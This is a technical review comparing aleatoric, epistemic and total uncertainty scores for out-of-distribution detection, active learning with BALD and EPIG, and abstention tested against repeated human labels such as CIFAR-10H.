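Schweighofer, Aichberger and colleagues (2024) compared the scores on more datasets in *On Information-Theoretic Measures of Predictive Uncertainty*. They trained ensembles of ten networks on each of CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100, SVHN and Tiny ImageNet. For each ensemble, they used the other three datasets and LSUN, a collection of photographs of scenes and objects, as OOD data. This gave 16 pairs of training and OOD datasets, and they repeated the experiment five times.

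All their scores come from one formula, the cross-entropy between the prediction p of the model in use and a stand-in q for the true label probabilities:

cross-entropy(p, q) = H(p) + KL(p ‖ q).

They call the first term aleatoric uncertainty, the second epistemic uncertainty, and their sum total uncertainty. Each of p and q can be a single network's prediction, the averaged prediction, or each member's prediction in turn with the results averaged, so the formula gives nine versions of the split. Using each member in turn for p and the averaged prediction for q gives the standard split into average entropy and mutual information.

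Averaged over the 16 pairs, two total scores did best. One is the entropy of the averaged prediction. The other adds the members' average entropy to their disagreement, averaged over all pairs of members. The scores that did worse used disagreement alone. For the two-member ensemble that predicts 0.9 and 0.1, the pairwise total is 0.325 + 0.879 = 1.204 nats, most of which is disagreement. The ordinary entropy is 0.693, and the mutual information of 0.368 makes up about half of it. Including disagreement therefore does not make a score perform badly if the score also includes the members' own uncertainty.

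An epistemic score performed best on only one of the 16 pairs, with Tiny ImageNet as the familiar data and images of house numbers as the OOD data. Schweighofer and colleagues also tried two other common measures of detection performance, which ranked the scores in the same order as AUROC.

They conclude that aleatoric uncertainty often plays a dominant role in OOD detection. This conclusion depends partly on their terminology. If the averaged prediction is used as both p and q, the epistemic term is zero, and the entropy of the averaged prediction counts as both aleatoric and total. Most papers would call it only total. That score performed best with ResNet-18, the architecture in their main results. With two other architectures, DenseNet-169 and RegNet-Y, the best score was the average entropy of the members. Everyone in this literature counts that score as aleatoric, so the epistemic scores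 performed worse under either terminology.

### Corrupted images

The same researchers found the opposite result when they tried to use the CIFAR-10 ensembles to separate ordinary test images from the corrupted copies in CIFAR-10-C. This dataset applies 15 types of corruption at five levels of severity. A corrupted picture of a horse still shows a horse, so the correct label does not change.

At middle severities the epistemic scores did better than the aleatoric and total scores, but at the highest severity all three did about equally well. These results average over the 15 corruptions, so they don't show whether some types of corruption favour epistemic scores more than others.

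This agrees with Kotelevskii and Panov's results on blurred images, though the two studies used different scores, ensemble sizes and corruptions. It also rules out one simple explanation of the other experiments, that ensemble disagreement is too poor an estimate to be useful. Schweighofer and colleagues trained the CIFAR-10 ensembles the same way for both tests, and disagreement was the better score in one test and the worse score in the other.

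### How similar are the two scores?

If the aleatoric and epistemic scores ranked all images nearly the same, it would hardly matter which one a detector used. Mucsányi and colleagues (2024) tested 19 uncertainty methods and found rank correlations of at least 0.78 between the two scores.

Such high correlations make it hard to treat the two estimates as separate quantities, for example when deciding whether an uncertain prediction calls for more data. The estimates could still be correct, because an image that is hard for people to label may also be hard for a network to learn, and the true values would then be correlated too.

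Schweighofer and colleagues adopted the same check and found that how similarly the scores rank images depends on the images. On CIFAR-10 test images, which were familiar to the networks, there were groups of highly correlated scores. On LSUN, which was OOD, most correlations were low, although epistemic scores connected by simple formulas remained correlated with one another.

A correlation between two scores on familiar images is little evidence that they detect OOD images equally well, because AUROC depends on how the OOD images rank against the familiar ones. Suppose two scores rank the familiar images identically, but one places every OOD image above all the familiar images and the other places every OOD image below them. Their rank correlation on the familiar images is 1, but their AUROCs are 1 and 0.

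### Larger images, and what an ensemble adds

CIFAR images measure only 32 by 32 pixels, and Schweighofer and colleagues shrank their other images to match. Mutual information can also do badly on larger images. On some OOD datasets for ImageNet-scale networks, its false-positive rate was 30–40% higher than that of a single network's entropy. The false-positive rate here is the share of one group of images, in-distribution or OOD, that a detector misclassifies when its threshold is set to classify 95% of the other group correctly.

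An ensemble's disagreement can detect OOD inputs less well than a single network does, even though ensembles are usually better at OOD detection. The benefit of an ensemble can come from averaging instead of disagreement. Each network tends to be less confident on unfamiliar images, which makes it an imperfect detector of them. Averaging several imperfect detectors should improve the result, just as averaging several classifiers improves accuracy. If this explanation is right, researchers should average whatever score works best for a single network. Averaging the energy score, which uses the network's logits instead of its probabilities, does beat the usual ensemble scores.

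Much of an ensemble's advantage may also come from its size. A single larger network with a similar total number of parameters often performs about as well, even though it has no members to disagree. The good reputation of deep ensembles for OOD detection is therefore not evidence that disagreement is the right score.

### Experiments in which epistemic scores did best

In regression, the evidence is more favourable to excess risk. *Uncertainty Quantification for Regression using Proper Scoring Rules* (2025) reports experiments with networks that predict the number formed by a mosaic of four handwritten digits. Averaged over all pairs of familiar and OOD datasets, estimates of excess risk were generally the best OOD scores. The best of these compared the ensemble members' predictions pair by pair. The paper presents this as agreeing with the assumption in earlier work, including that of Kotelevskii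 and his co-authors, although the experiments on classifiers in that work by Kotelevskii and his co-authors had given mixed results.

Regression might be different because a regression network usually predicts the amount of noise as a separate output. The mosaics have almost no noise to predict, because the four digits determine the number, so training doesn't teach the network to raise that output on an image of something else. A classifier has no separate output for noise, so its class probabilities have to represent every kind of uncertainty. If an unfamiliar image weakens the evidence for all the classes, the entropy of the prediction rises, and the standard calculation counts that increase as aleatoric.

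Kendall and Gal's results fit this explanation. Their aleatoric score rose on unfamiliar scenes in pixel labelling, a classification task, but not in depth estimation, a regression task. Two experiments are not enough to establish a general rule, especially since neither was designed to compare the two kinds of task. But most of the results against epistemic scores come from classifiers, so they may not hold for regression.

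*Uncertainty Quantification for Machine Learning* compares mutual information only with other epistemic scores, so its good result there does not show whether it would have beaten the aleatoric or total scores of the same networks. In Kotelevskii and Panov's experiment with CIFAR-100 networks and house numbers, Bregman information was also the best of the three epistemic scores, at 0.751, but this was still about 0.10 lower than the result for the average risk of the members.

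### Are the benchmarks short of ambiguous images?

Schweighofer and colleagues suggest that aleatoric scores may do well because the datasets contain little label noise, which would mean few false alarms on ambiguous images. Smith and Gal had suspected the same of earlier test sets.

A short calculation shows how much this could matter. Suppose someone adds ambiguous images to the familiar test set without changing the networks. In the worst case for the aleatoric score, each added image has a higher aleatoric score than every OOD image and a lower epistemic score than every OOD image. If the added images make up a share s of the familiar data, an aleatoric AUROC of A falls to A(1 − s), and an epistemic AUROC of E rises to E(1 − s) + s. The two are equal when

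s = (A − E) / (1 + A − E).

For Kotelevskii and Panov's CIFAR-10 networks, with house numbers as the OOD data, the average risk of the members had an AUROC of 0.9455 and Bregman information had an AUROC of 0.9339. A share of 1.1% would be enough to make them equal. For the CIFAR-100 networks, where the lead was about 0.10, the share would have to be at least 9%.

A lack of ambiguous images could therefore explain the narrow wins on CIFAR-10. It explains the wide wins on CIFAR-100 less convincingly, unless a tenth of a realistic test set would be as ambiguous as the calculation assumes. Some applications may well have that much ambiguity, and Mukhoti and colleagues deliberately made half of the familiar images ambiguous in their ambiguous-digit experiment.

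Low noise also explains only why an aleatoric score is not at a disadvantage. To win, the score must be higher on OOD images than on in-distribution ones, and more reliably so than the epistemic score. The digit mosaics have almost no label noise either, yet excess risk did best on them.

Kotelevskii and Panov could have tested the explanation more directly. They trained ensembles on noisy versions of CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, which they made by randomly swapping the labels of certain pairs of classes. But they used those ensembles to see which score best detected misclassified images, and Bayes risk did best, as they expected. That result doesn't show whether noisy training labels would have changed the order of the scores in OOD detection. Running the OOD tests on the same ensembles would show this with little extra work.

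### Undefined labels or poor estimates?

Kotelevskii and Panov prefer a different explanation. An image of an unknown class, such as the pigeon shown to a cat-or-dog classifier, has no well-defined label probabilities, so they think the ensemble's predictions approximate the truth poorly. A blurred image of a known class has well-defined label probabilities, which the ensemble can approximate reasonably well.

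This fits the division between soft and hard cases, but it does not explain why Bayes risk works better on unknown classes, because Bayes risk depends on the same label probabilities. If the pigeon has no such probabilities, its Bayes risk and excess risk are both undefined. The average entropy of the members then does not estimate aleatoric uncertainty, and its success must come from some other property of the networks.

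Having too few ensemble members is unlikely to be the main reason excess risk did poorly, since the ensembles had 20, four times the number that Lakshminarayanan and colleagues recommended. The choice of formula doesn't matter much either. When networks trained on CIFAR-100 were tested on images of house numbers, the three estimates of excess risk that Kotelevskii and Panov tried had AUROCs between 0.728 and 0.751. But all three estimates come from the same ensemble, whose members share an architecture and a training procedure. If the members make the same mistakes on house numbers, no formula applied to their predictions will recover the missing disagreement.

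The sharp drop in AUROC when the training loss and the score did not match also suggests that the estimates of excess risk are unreliable, as does Fellaji and Pennerath's evidence that mutual information can collapse in large networks. But images of unknown classes cannot settle the question, because they have no true excess risk to compare the estimates with. It makes more sense to ask why the members make the predictions they do.

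### Networks that hesitate on unfamiliar images

In a research note, Andreas (2021) raised a possibility that fits these results better. Ideally, a classifier would give every class the same probability when an input is unfamiliar. Its prediction would then be a mixture of its ordinary prediction, weighted by the probability that the input is familiar, and a uniform prediction, weighted by the probability that it is not. High entropy would then be a sign of an OOD input. Andreas considers what happens to epistemic uncertainty as the members of an ensemble get better at approximating this ideal.

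Suppose a two-member ensemble classifies images into ten classes. On an unfamiliar image, the first member's ordinary prediction assigns probability 1 to one class, and the second member's assigns probability 1 to another. The table shows the scores in nats as the weight on the uniform prediction increases for both members.

| Weight on the uniform prediction | Average entropy | Mutual information | Entropy of the average |
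|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.693 | 0.693 |
| 0.5 | 1.677 | 0.244 | 1.921 |
| 0.9 | 2.266 | 0.018 | 2.284 |
| 1 | 2.303 | 0 | 2.303 |

When both members of a two-model ensemble are confident about an unfamiliar image, only their disagreement shows that something is wrong. As each member gets better at recognizing that the image is unfamiliar, both predictions approach uniform, so mutual information falls to zero and average entropy rises to its maximum. The entropy of the averaged prediction is never low during this change, because it is the sum of mutual information and average entropy.

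The experiments give good evidence that real networks make more spread-out predictions on unfamiliar images, at least to some extent. For networks trained on CIFAR-10, the average risk of the ensemble members separated house numbers from familiar photographs with an AUROC of about 0.95. This would be impossible if the individual networks were usually as confident on house numbers as on familiar photographs. Their predictions on house numbers only have to be more spread out than on most familiar images, not close to uniform.

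The same account may explain the results on corrupted images. A moderately corrupted image of a horse keeps many of a horse's features, so each network may give high probability to one class, but the class may differ between networks. That resembles the top row of the table. With heavier corruption, each network gives less probability to its top class, and the aleatoric score catches up with the epistemic one. Schweighofer and colleagues did not test this explanation, but it predicts the pattern they found, in which epistemic scores did better at middle severities and had no advantage at the highest.

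This would be a problem for excess risk itself as well as for its estimates. Suppose, by convention, that a uniform prediction counts as correct for an unfamiliar image. In the example, the excess risk of the averaged prediction under log loss then falls from 0.335 nats to 0.017 nats as the weight on the uniform prediction rises from 0.5 to 0.9. Even a detector that measured excess risk perfectly would therefore get worse at finding unfamiliar images as the networks' predictions on them improved. Outlier exposure, which trains networks to give uniform predictions on unfamiliar images, would make the problem worse.

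A detector could also fail with a perfect estimate of excess risk if the network still has a lot to learn about the familiar classes. This is likely with CIFAR-100, which has only 500 training images per class, against 5,000 in CIFAR-10. Networks trained on it probably have high excess risk on many familiar test images, and a detector based on excess risk would flag those images. This may partly explain why excess risk lost by so much more with the CIFAR-100 networks. It cannot be the full explanation, because a network's own entropy also tends to be high on familiar images that are hard for it to classify.

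### Choosing a score when the type of shift is unknown

For classifiers, the results depend mainly on how the OOD images differ from the training data. The average entropy of the ensemble members' predictions, or the entropy of their averaged prediction, is usually the better score for images of unknown classes. Mutual information or another measure of disagreement between members is better when the OOD images are moderately degraded pictures of known classes. An epistemic score would also do better if many in-distribution images were ambiguous, but the standard benchmarks contain too few such images to show this.

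Someone who deploys a classifier rarely knows in advance which kind of unfamiliar image it will receive, and Kotelevskii and Panov recommend total risk for that situation. Over their eight pairs of datasets, total risk was never more than 0.034 below the best of the three risks, while Bayes risk fell as much as 0.062 below the best and excess risk as much as 0.109. Total risk lost the most on blurred CIFAR-100 images, where disagreement between the members was the better signal and adding their own entropy weakened it.

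## Experiments on choosing data to label

Label noise does more damage in active learning than in OOD detection, because every label costs money. A label for a digit too smudged to read teaches the model almost nothing, but total entropy ranks such digits near the top, even after many have been labelled. Houlsby and colleagues describe this as a known fault of maximum entropy sampling, which picks the input whose averaged prediction has the highest entropy. In toy classification problems, it repeatedly chose inputs in noisy regions or near the boundary between classes.

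### How BALD values a label

BALD avoids this fault. Houlsby and colleagues derived it in four steps:

1. The goal is to learn the parameters, so the ideal set of labels would leave the posterior with the lowest possible entropy. Finding that set is NP-hard, so they choose one input at a time.
2. Nobody knows the label in advance. The value of an input is therefore the current entropy of the posterior minus its average entropy after the label, weighted by how probable the model considers each label.
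3. Calculating this directly would take a new posterior for every candidate and every possible label, plus the entropy of a distribution over all the parameters.
4. The difference is the mutual information between the label and the parameters, so the current posterior and the entropies of its predictions are enough to calculate it.

For example, suppose two hypotheses are equally plausible. At input A, both give the first label a probability of 0.5. At input B, one gives it 0.9 and the other 0.3. The averaged prediction has an entropy of 0.693 at A and 0.673 at B, so maximum entropy sampling picks A, even though a label there can't favour either hypothesis. BALD gives A a score of 0 and B a score of 0.205, so it picks B. Step 2 gives the same score for B, because a label there lowers the uncertainty about which hypothesis is right from 0.693 to 0.488 on average.

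If the posterior is right, labeling an input with a BALD score of zero gives no information about the model's parameters. Among inputs with positive scores, however, labeling those with higher scores doesn't necessarily make the model more accurate.

### Early results with deep networks

In *Deep Bayesian Active Learning with Image Data*, Gal, Islam and Ghahramani (2017) applied BALD to deep image classifiers, using Monte Carlo dropout to approximate the posterior. They started with 20 labelled MNIST digits, added the ten highest-scoring digits in each round, and averaged the results over three runs. The table shows how many labels it took to reach a given test error with each score.

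| Acquisition score | 10% error | 5% error |
|---|---|---|
| Variation ratio | 120 | 295 |
| BALD | 145 | 335 |
| Entropy of the averaged prediction | 165 | 355 |
| Mean standard deviation | 230 | 695 |
| Random choice | 255 | 835 |

BALD needed 60% fewer labels than random choice to reach 5% error, which is good evidence for the weak claim. The results support the strong claim less well. The variation ratio performed best, and Gal and colleagues define it as one minus the highest probability in the averaged prediction. This is the total risk the model expects under zero-one loss, so it measures total uncertainty. The mean standard deviation measures only how much the predicted probabilities vary between dropout passes, and it performed worst of the four uncertainty scores. BALD beat entropy, but by only 20 labels, or two rounds of labelling.

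Beluch, Genewein and colleagues (2018), in *The power of ensembles for active learning in image classification*, used ensembles of five networks instead of dropout. Their main score was the share of members that do not vote for the most popular class. They call this a variation ratio, but unlike the score of that name in the table, it is zero whenever all the members pick the same class, so it measures disagreement. On CIFAR-10, choosing images by this score took 29% fewer labels to reach 85% accuracy than choosing them by the entropy of a single network.

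Part of that saving comes from the ensemble's better predictions, since averaging several networks usually raises accuracy whichever images people label. To isolate the effect of the score, Beluch and colleagues compared each method with the same kind of model trained on randomly chosen images. On CIFAR-10, the average gain was 3.19 percentage points for the ensemble, 2.23 for dropout and 2.30 for the single network. The entropy of one network, which does not measure disagreement between networks, achieved about 70% of the ensemble's gain. Selecting images by epistemic uncertainty alone did not improve the results, although Beluch and colleagues had thought it promising.

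### What one label is worth

Benchmarks judge an acquisition score by the accuracy of the retrained model, so the ideal score can be worked out from that goal. Let D be the current labelled set and R(D) the total risk of a model trained on D, averaged over the test inputs. If people label the input x and the label turns out to be y, the risk after retraining is R(D + (x, y)). The value of labelling x is then

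expected error reduction = R(D) − Σ p(y) R(D + (x, y)), summed over the labels y.

Roy and McCallum introduced this score in 2001. It is the best possible score when one label remains in the budget. Paplhám and colleagues point out that, with a larger budget, repeatedly choosing the best single label does not generally give the best set.

Retraining does not change the Bayes risk, so the expected reduction in error equals the expected reduction in excess risk over the whole test distribution. But the current excess risk at x does not measure how much a label would help there, how often similar inputs occur, or whether the label would improve predictions elsewhere.

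These differences can reverse the ranking. Suppose there are two unrelated types of input, with numeric labels that have a noise variance of 1. For each type, the model predicts the average of the labels it has seen, so its average excess risk under squared loss is 1/n after n labels of that type. The BALD scores in the table assume normally distributed noise and a flat prior.

| | Common type | Rare type |
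|---|---|---|
| Share of test inputs | all but one in a million | one in a million |
| Labels so far | 100 | 1 |
| Excess risk now | 0.01 | 1 |
| Excess risk after one more label | 0.0099 | 0.5 |
| BALD (nats) | 0.005 | 0.347 |
| Expected error reduction | 0.000099 | 0.0000005 |

The rare type has 100 times the excess risk and about 70 times the BALD score, but a label for the common type is worth about 200 times as much as one for the rare type. A label would halve the model's large error on the rare type, but hardly any test inputs would benefit. Every quantity in the table is exact, so better uncertainty estimates would not change the outcome. Conversely, a label at an input with modest excess risk may be very valuable if it corrects the predictions for many similar inputs.

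Expected error reduction is rarely practical for deep networks. It requires estimates of the true label probabilities and the test risk, which are both unknown. With a pool of 50,000 images and ten classes, one round would also require training 500,000 networks.

### Choosing labels for their effect on predictions

Bickford Smith, Kirsch and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Oriented Bayesian Active Learning*, trace BALD's problem with rare inputs to its objective, which counts all information about the parameters equally, regardless of which inputs the model will have to make predictions for. They prove that when a Gaussian process has to make predictions only for inputs between 0 and 1, observations placed ever further from that interval can provide unlimited information about the function while the information they provide about the predictions shrinks to zero.

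This matters most when the pool is large, because a larger pool contains more strange inputs. In a simulated problem with two classes and two-dimensional inputs, Bickford Smith and colleagues found that BALD became less accurate as the pool grew, even though every pool came from the same distribution. With a pool of 100,000 inputs and a limit of 50 labels, BALD did far worse than random choice because it favoured inputs at the outer edges of the space.

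Their alternative, expected predictive information gain (EPIG), scores a candidate x by the mutual information between its label y and the unknown label y\* of a test input x\*, averaged over random test inputs. This is how much the label at x should lower the entropy of a typical test prediction. Under log loss, EPIG ranks candidates by the expected loss after labelling, using the model's own beliefs in place of the truth and a Bayesian update in place of retraining. It therefore approximates expected error reduction without retraining. In the example with two types, EPIG is about 340 times higher for the common type, so it ranks them correctly.

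The label at x can carry information about y\* only through the parameters, so EPIG can never exceed BALD, and both are zero at an input where all the plausible models agree. A label is therefore useful only if the plausible models disagree at its input, but the amount of disagreement does not determine how useful the label is.

Bickford Smith and colleagues tested this on three versions of MNIST:

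- In the curated version, all ten digits were equally common in the pool and the test set.
- In the unbalanced version, the digits 5 to 9 were ten times as common in the pool as 0 to 4, but all were equally common in the test set.
- In the redundant version, the task was to tell 1 from 7, and the other eight digits in the pool received the label "neither".

EPIG beat BALD, total entropy and random choice on all three versions. Its lead over BALD was largest on the redundant version, where most of the pool was irrelevant to the task. EPIG still did well when Bickford Smith and colleagues took the target inputs from the pool instead of the true test distribution.

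Another limitation of EPIG, according to *Informed Initialization for Bayesian Optimization and Active Learning* (2025), is that it ignores how much a label would help to learn a model's hyperparameters, such as how quickly a Gaussian process may vary. A label that makes these more certain might do little for the next prediction but improve many later ones.

### Mutual information against total entropy

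Schweighofer and colleagues tested the strong claim by training the same kind of ensemble throughout, with five small convolutional networks in each round, and changing only the score. On MNIST they started with 20 labels, two per digit, and added five labels per round.

Mutual information was the best epistemic score, but the entropy of the averaged prediction matched it, and the average entropy of the ensemble members also did very well. The other two epistemic scores, one comparing the members with each other and one comparing the average prediction with each member, were the worst of all the scores. Both can become extremely large if a single member gives some label almost no probability, which may make them unreliable with only five members.

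Choosing digits at random worked better than choosing them by any uncertainty score until the training set reached about 100 digits. Schweighofer and colleagues suggest that networks trained on so few labels are too poorly determined to be useful for selecting digits.

The experiment on Fashion-MNIST, a set of small pictures of clothing, began with 1,000 labels and added 15 per round. All three epistemic scores, including mutual information, performed worse than the entropy of the averaged prediction and the average entropy of the members. Random selection performed about as well as the epistemic scores up to roughly 1,500 labels and slightly better after that. Even the weak claim failed here, although the results varied considerably between the ten runs.

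The argument about wasted labels implies the opposite pattern. Schweighofer and colleagues note that the class boundaries are less clear in Fashion-MNIST than in MNIST, so total entropy should waste more labels there. One explanation is that the average entropy of the ensemble members is a poor measure of label noise. A network trained on 1,000 images may assign similar probabilities to shirt and coat because it has not yet learned the difference. If all five networks do this, the standard calculation counts their uncertainty as aleatoric, even though more labels would reduce it.

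*Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty* (2025), which Bickford Smith co-wrote, reports the opposite result. In experiments with setups from that group's earlier work, BALD led to more accurate models than total entropy did. This was surprising because total entropy seemed to be the better estimate of how far predictive entropy would fall with unlimited data. The paper's explanation is that active learning retrains the model after a few labels, so this long-run fall is the wrong target. In two simple simulated models, BALD was a better estimate of how much information one new label would give about the model's parameters than of the long-run fall in entropy. On this view, BALD can be useful even if it doesn't measure reducible uncertainty accurately.

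The number of labels per round also affects such comparisons. BALD scores each input separately, so if the pool contains ten near-copies of an unusual image, all ten get a high score, even though labeling one would remove most of the uncertainty about the other nine. *BatchBALD* (2019) found that BALD performed substantially worse on MNIST as the number of labels per round rose from 1 to 40. Scoring the whole batch jointly avoids the duplication, and in one of the paper's experiments the joint score beat random choice while BALD did not. Duplicates could explain part of BALD's poor result on Fashion-MNIST, though total entropy also scores inputs separately and did better.

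### Disagreement about the most likely class

Mutual information estimates excess risk under the log loss, and other losses give other estimates. Hofman, Sale and Hüllermeier (2025), in *Uncertainty Quantification with Proper Scoring Rules*, compared the epistemic scores for the log loss, the Brier score and the zero-one loss. The zero-one score takes the difference between each member's highest class probability and the probability that member gives to the most likely class in the averaged prediction, then averages these differences over the members.

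The table shows how the zero-one score can reverse the order of two inputs with two possible labels.

| Probability of the first label, by member | Mutual information (nats) | Zero-one score |
|---|---|---|
| 0.90 and 0.60 | 0.063 | 0 |
| 0.55 and 0.40 | 0.011 | 0.05 |

The members differ more at the first input than at the second, but they agree on the answer at the first and favour different answers at the second. Hofman and colleagues argue that a label helps most when the predicted class is uncertain, because the benchmark counts only wrong answers. They used dropout networks on MNIST, Fashion-MNIST and several sets of small medical images, with 50 rounds and three runs per dataset. The zero-one score gave the most accurate models on every dataset they show.

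This result supports excess risk as a score, as long as its loss matches the one used to judge the model. But the experiment compared only epistemic scores, so it does not show that any of them would beat total entropy. The variation ratio, which came first in Gal and colleagues' experiment, is also based on zero-one loss but measures total uncertainty, so the zero-one score's advantage may come from the choice of loss and not from removing the aleatoric part. Hofman and colleagues also labelled at least 100 images per round, more than the 40 at which BALD had already deteriorated in the *BatchBALD* experiments. Near-copies within a batch may have hurt mutual information more than the zero-one score, though nobody has tested this.

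*Uncertainty Quantification for Machine Learning*, a later version of the same work, recommends the zero-one score for active learning but mutual information for OOD detection, which makes it hard to defend using a single epistemic score for both.

Paplhám and colleagues found a similar mismatch in 2026, in a larger benchmark of 14 uncertainty methods. They ranked the methods on OOD detection and on active learning, using each method's epistemic estimate for both, and calculated the correlation between the two rankings. It was about 0.35 for CIFAR-10 and ranged from −0.30 to 0.64, with a median of −0.21, for five smaller collections of images from fields such as microscopy. Methods that detect unfamiliar images well are therefore not reliably good at choosing images to label. Poor estimates probably aren't the whole reason, because choosing images by their true excess risk also generally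 did worse than using standard scores in their tests.

### Clean labels and curated pools

Most of these experiments use small, clean image datasets, where the main weakness of total entropy is hard to see: it can't distinguish noisy images from informative ones. Nearly every MNIST digit has one clear label, so total entropy rarely selects a noisy image. A few noisy images could change this, because active learning uses only the top of the ranking. Schweighofer and colleagues' Fashion-MNIST pool had 49,000 images. If 2% of them had random labels and the highest entropy in the pool, total entropy would select only from those 980 images for the first 65 rounds. In OOD detection, the same share of ambiguous images would barely change the AUROC. A tie between total entropy and mutual information on MNIST is therefore weak evidence about how they would compare on a pool of blurred medical scans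 on which doctors disagree.

Curated pools also hide the main weakness of mutual information, because BALD has few irrelevant images to choose when every image in the pool belongs to the task. Bickford Smith and colleagues point out that such pools make random choice unusually strong, because a random sample from the pool has the same distribution as the test set. Random choice would probably do worse on an unbalanced pool, where it would mostly select the common classes. Beluch and colleagues tested an ensemble on a diabetic eye disease dataset in which only 19% of the images showed disease. The ensemble selected diseased eyes more often than random choice did, and its final predictions were better.

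The Fashion-MNIST result, though from a small dataset, shows that mutual information is not always the best acquisition score, but not which score would work best on noisier data. There is less evidence from uncurated pools, and it does not clearly favour epistemic scores. Bickford Smith and colleagues cite 2021 experiments by Karamcheti and others, in which models learned to answer questions about pictures. BALD beat random choice only after the researchers removed a substantial part of the data from the uncurated pools.

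## Tests against repeated human labels, where excess risk can be measured

Measuring the excess risk at an input requires the true probabilities of its labels, and most datasets supply only one label per image. Johnson, Tarlow and colleagues (2024), in *Experts Don't Cheat*, explain the difficulty with a model that gives a coin a 50% chance of heads. The prediction is perfect if the coin is fair. But the model may be unable to tell apart two kinds of coin with opposite biases, and then it is wrong about both. Suppose half the coins land heads 90% of the time and the other half 10% of the time. If each coin is tossed once, about half the tosses come up heads, just as with fair coins, so the difference would not show however many coins were tossed.

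Tossing each coin twice would distinguish fair coins from an equal mix of coins that land heads 90% or 10% of the time. Fair coins give the same result twice in 50% of cases, and the biased coins do so in 82%. Johnson and colleagues built a training method on this idea. Their model predicts two independent labels for each input and receives the first before it predicts the second. If the model already has the true probabilities, the first label doesn't improve its second prediction. With the biased coins, one head should raise the predicted probability of a second head from 0.5 to 0.82. Multiplying that increase by the original 0.5 gives 0.16, the squared distance between the prediction of 0.5 and the true value of 0.9 or 0.1. Johnson and colleagues proved that this calculation gives the correct squared distance on average for any model whose predictions of pairs are calibrated. *Provable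 Uncertainty Decomposition via Higher-Order Calibration* (2024) gives guarantees for separating the two kinds of uncertainty, which also require several independent labels per input.

Researchers can use pairs of labels to measure the average error over all the inputs that a model treats alike, but they need many labels for one image to measure the excess risk at that image.

### How well votes replace the true probabilities

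If 30 of 50 people label an image "cat" and 20 label it "dog", the shares (0.6, 0.4) can stand in for the true probabilities. *Human uncertainty makes classification more robust* (Peterson, Battleday and colleagues, 2019) introduced CIFAR-10H, which has 511,400 human judgments of the 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images, about 50 per image. The images' low resolution helped, because people rarely disagree about sharp photographs of distinct objects. *Is one annotation enough?* (Schmarje, Grossmann and colleagues, 2022) introduced DCIC, a collection covering fields such as microscopy, plankton and tree species. APPA-REAL has 7,591 face photographs with about 250,000 guesses of the person's age, according to *Disentangling Model and Human Data Uncertainty in Apparent Facial Age Estimation* (2026).

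| Dataset | Images | Labels per image (mean) | Labels that match the majority |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10H | 10,000 | 51 | 95% |
| Plankton (DCIC) | 12,280 | 24 | 93% |
| Benthic (DCIC) | 4,867 | 4.5 | 83% |
| Treeversity#6 (DCIC) | 9,826 | 35 | 67% |
| Pig (DCIC) | 10,237 | 7 | 65% |
| APPA-REAL | 7,591 | 38 | (ages) |

When each image has only a few votes, the measured excess risk is too high on average. Suppose people are evenly split on an image and the model predicts exactly (0.5, 0.5), so its true excess risk is zero. Five votes can't split evenly, and the measured excess risk under log loss would average 0.12 nats. With 50 votes it would average 0.01. The measured Bayes risk is too low by the same amount, so some aleatoric uncertainty is measured as excess risk. The error is largest on ambiguous images and absent on images that everyone labels the same way. It hardly matters for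 CIFAR-10H, but it could matter for Benthic and Pig.

More votes would not fix every problem, because people also make careless mistakes. Schmarje and colleagues assume that the average vote approximates the true probabilities and do not separate mistakes from real ambiguity. *Probabilistic Contrastive Learning Recovers the Correct Aleatoric Uncertainty of Ambiguous Inputs* (2023) treats the CIFAR-10H votes as a possibly noisy measure of aleatoric uncertainty and adds a second test in which cropping the images removes information.

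Networks tested on CIFAR-10H learn from the original CIFAR-10 labels, not from these votes. Schmarje and colleagues show images labelled as cats in CIFAR-10 that as few as 4% of annotators called cats. A network that reproduced the original labels perfectly would still have a high measured excess risk on such images.

### Abstaining where the excess risk is high

Once excess risk has been measured, we can test directly how well a score detects it. Franc and Paplhám (2025) introduced the decision problem behind this test in *Epistemic Reject Option Prediction*. At each input, a model either predicts and incurs a loss equal to the excess risk of its prediction, or abstains and incurs a fixed loss δ. They proved that the best rule is to predict when the expected excess risk given the training data is at most δ, and to abstain otherwise. The proof compares the two losses at each input separately.

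Older rules for abstaining use the Bayes risk or the total risk, so they reject a fair coin toss even when the model correctly gives each side a probability of one half. The new rule accepts the toss because no predictor could do better. This would suit a system that can pass difficult inputs to a better-informed expert, since the expert could not predict a fair coin either, but not a system that has to avoid mistakes of every kind.

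Franc and Paplhám tried the rule on 3,000 simulated regression problems for each of several training-set sizes. The epistemic score did best at every size, though total uncertainty did almost as well when data were scarce. But the model family and the prior were exactly right in these simulations, so the score equalled the expected excess risk, and the theorem already implied that it would do best. The simulations don't show how well a neural network's estimates would do.

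To score an estimate without choosing δ, they used the area under the regret–coverage curve. Coverage is the share of inputs that the model accepts. For N test inputs, the calculation is:

1. Sort the inputs by the uncertainty score, lowest first.
2. For each k from 1 to N, accept the first k inputs and average their true excess risks.
3. Average the N results.

A lower area is better. Suppose four images have excess risks of 0, 0.2, 0.4 and 1.0. The table compares a score that ranks them perfectly with one that swaps the two middle images and one that puts the worst image first.

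| Images accepted | Perfect order | Middle two swapped | Worst image first |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 1.0 |
| 2 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.5 |
| 3 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.4 |
| 4 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| Area | 0.175 | 0.200 | 0.575 |

A random order gives 0.4 on average at every coverage, so its expected area is 0.4. Paplhám and colleagues rescale the area so that the perfect order gets 0 and a random order gets 1. The score with the swap then gets 0.11, and the score that accepts the worst image first gets 1.78. The rescaled area depends on the order of the images, not on the model's overall accuracy.

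The excess risk in this test includes errors from an unsuitable architecture or poor training, which Paplhám and colleagues do not separate from errors caused by limited data. More data removes much of the excess risk. When they trained networks on randomly chosen CIFAR-10 images, the mean fell from 2.19 nats with 2,000 labels to 0.59 with 10,000. A score meant to measure only the uncertainty from limited data could still do badly because it misses the other errors. That would be fair evidence against a claim that the score measures excess risk, but it would not show that the score fails at its narrower purpose.

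### Do the tasks favour the same methods?

Paplhám and colleagues compared fourteen uncertainty methods on CIFAR-10H and APPA-REAL, and fifteen on eight DCIC datasets. The methods included deep ensembles, Monte Carlo dropout, evidential networks and DDU. They ranked the methods separately by how well each one's epistemic score identified inputs with high excess risk, by OOD detection and by active learning. They used the same trained networks for the excess-risk and OOD rankings, so differences in training cannot explain why those two rankings differ.

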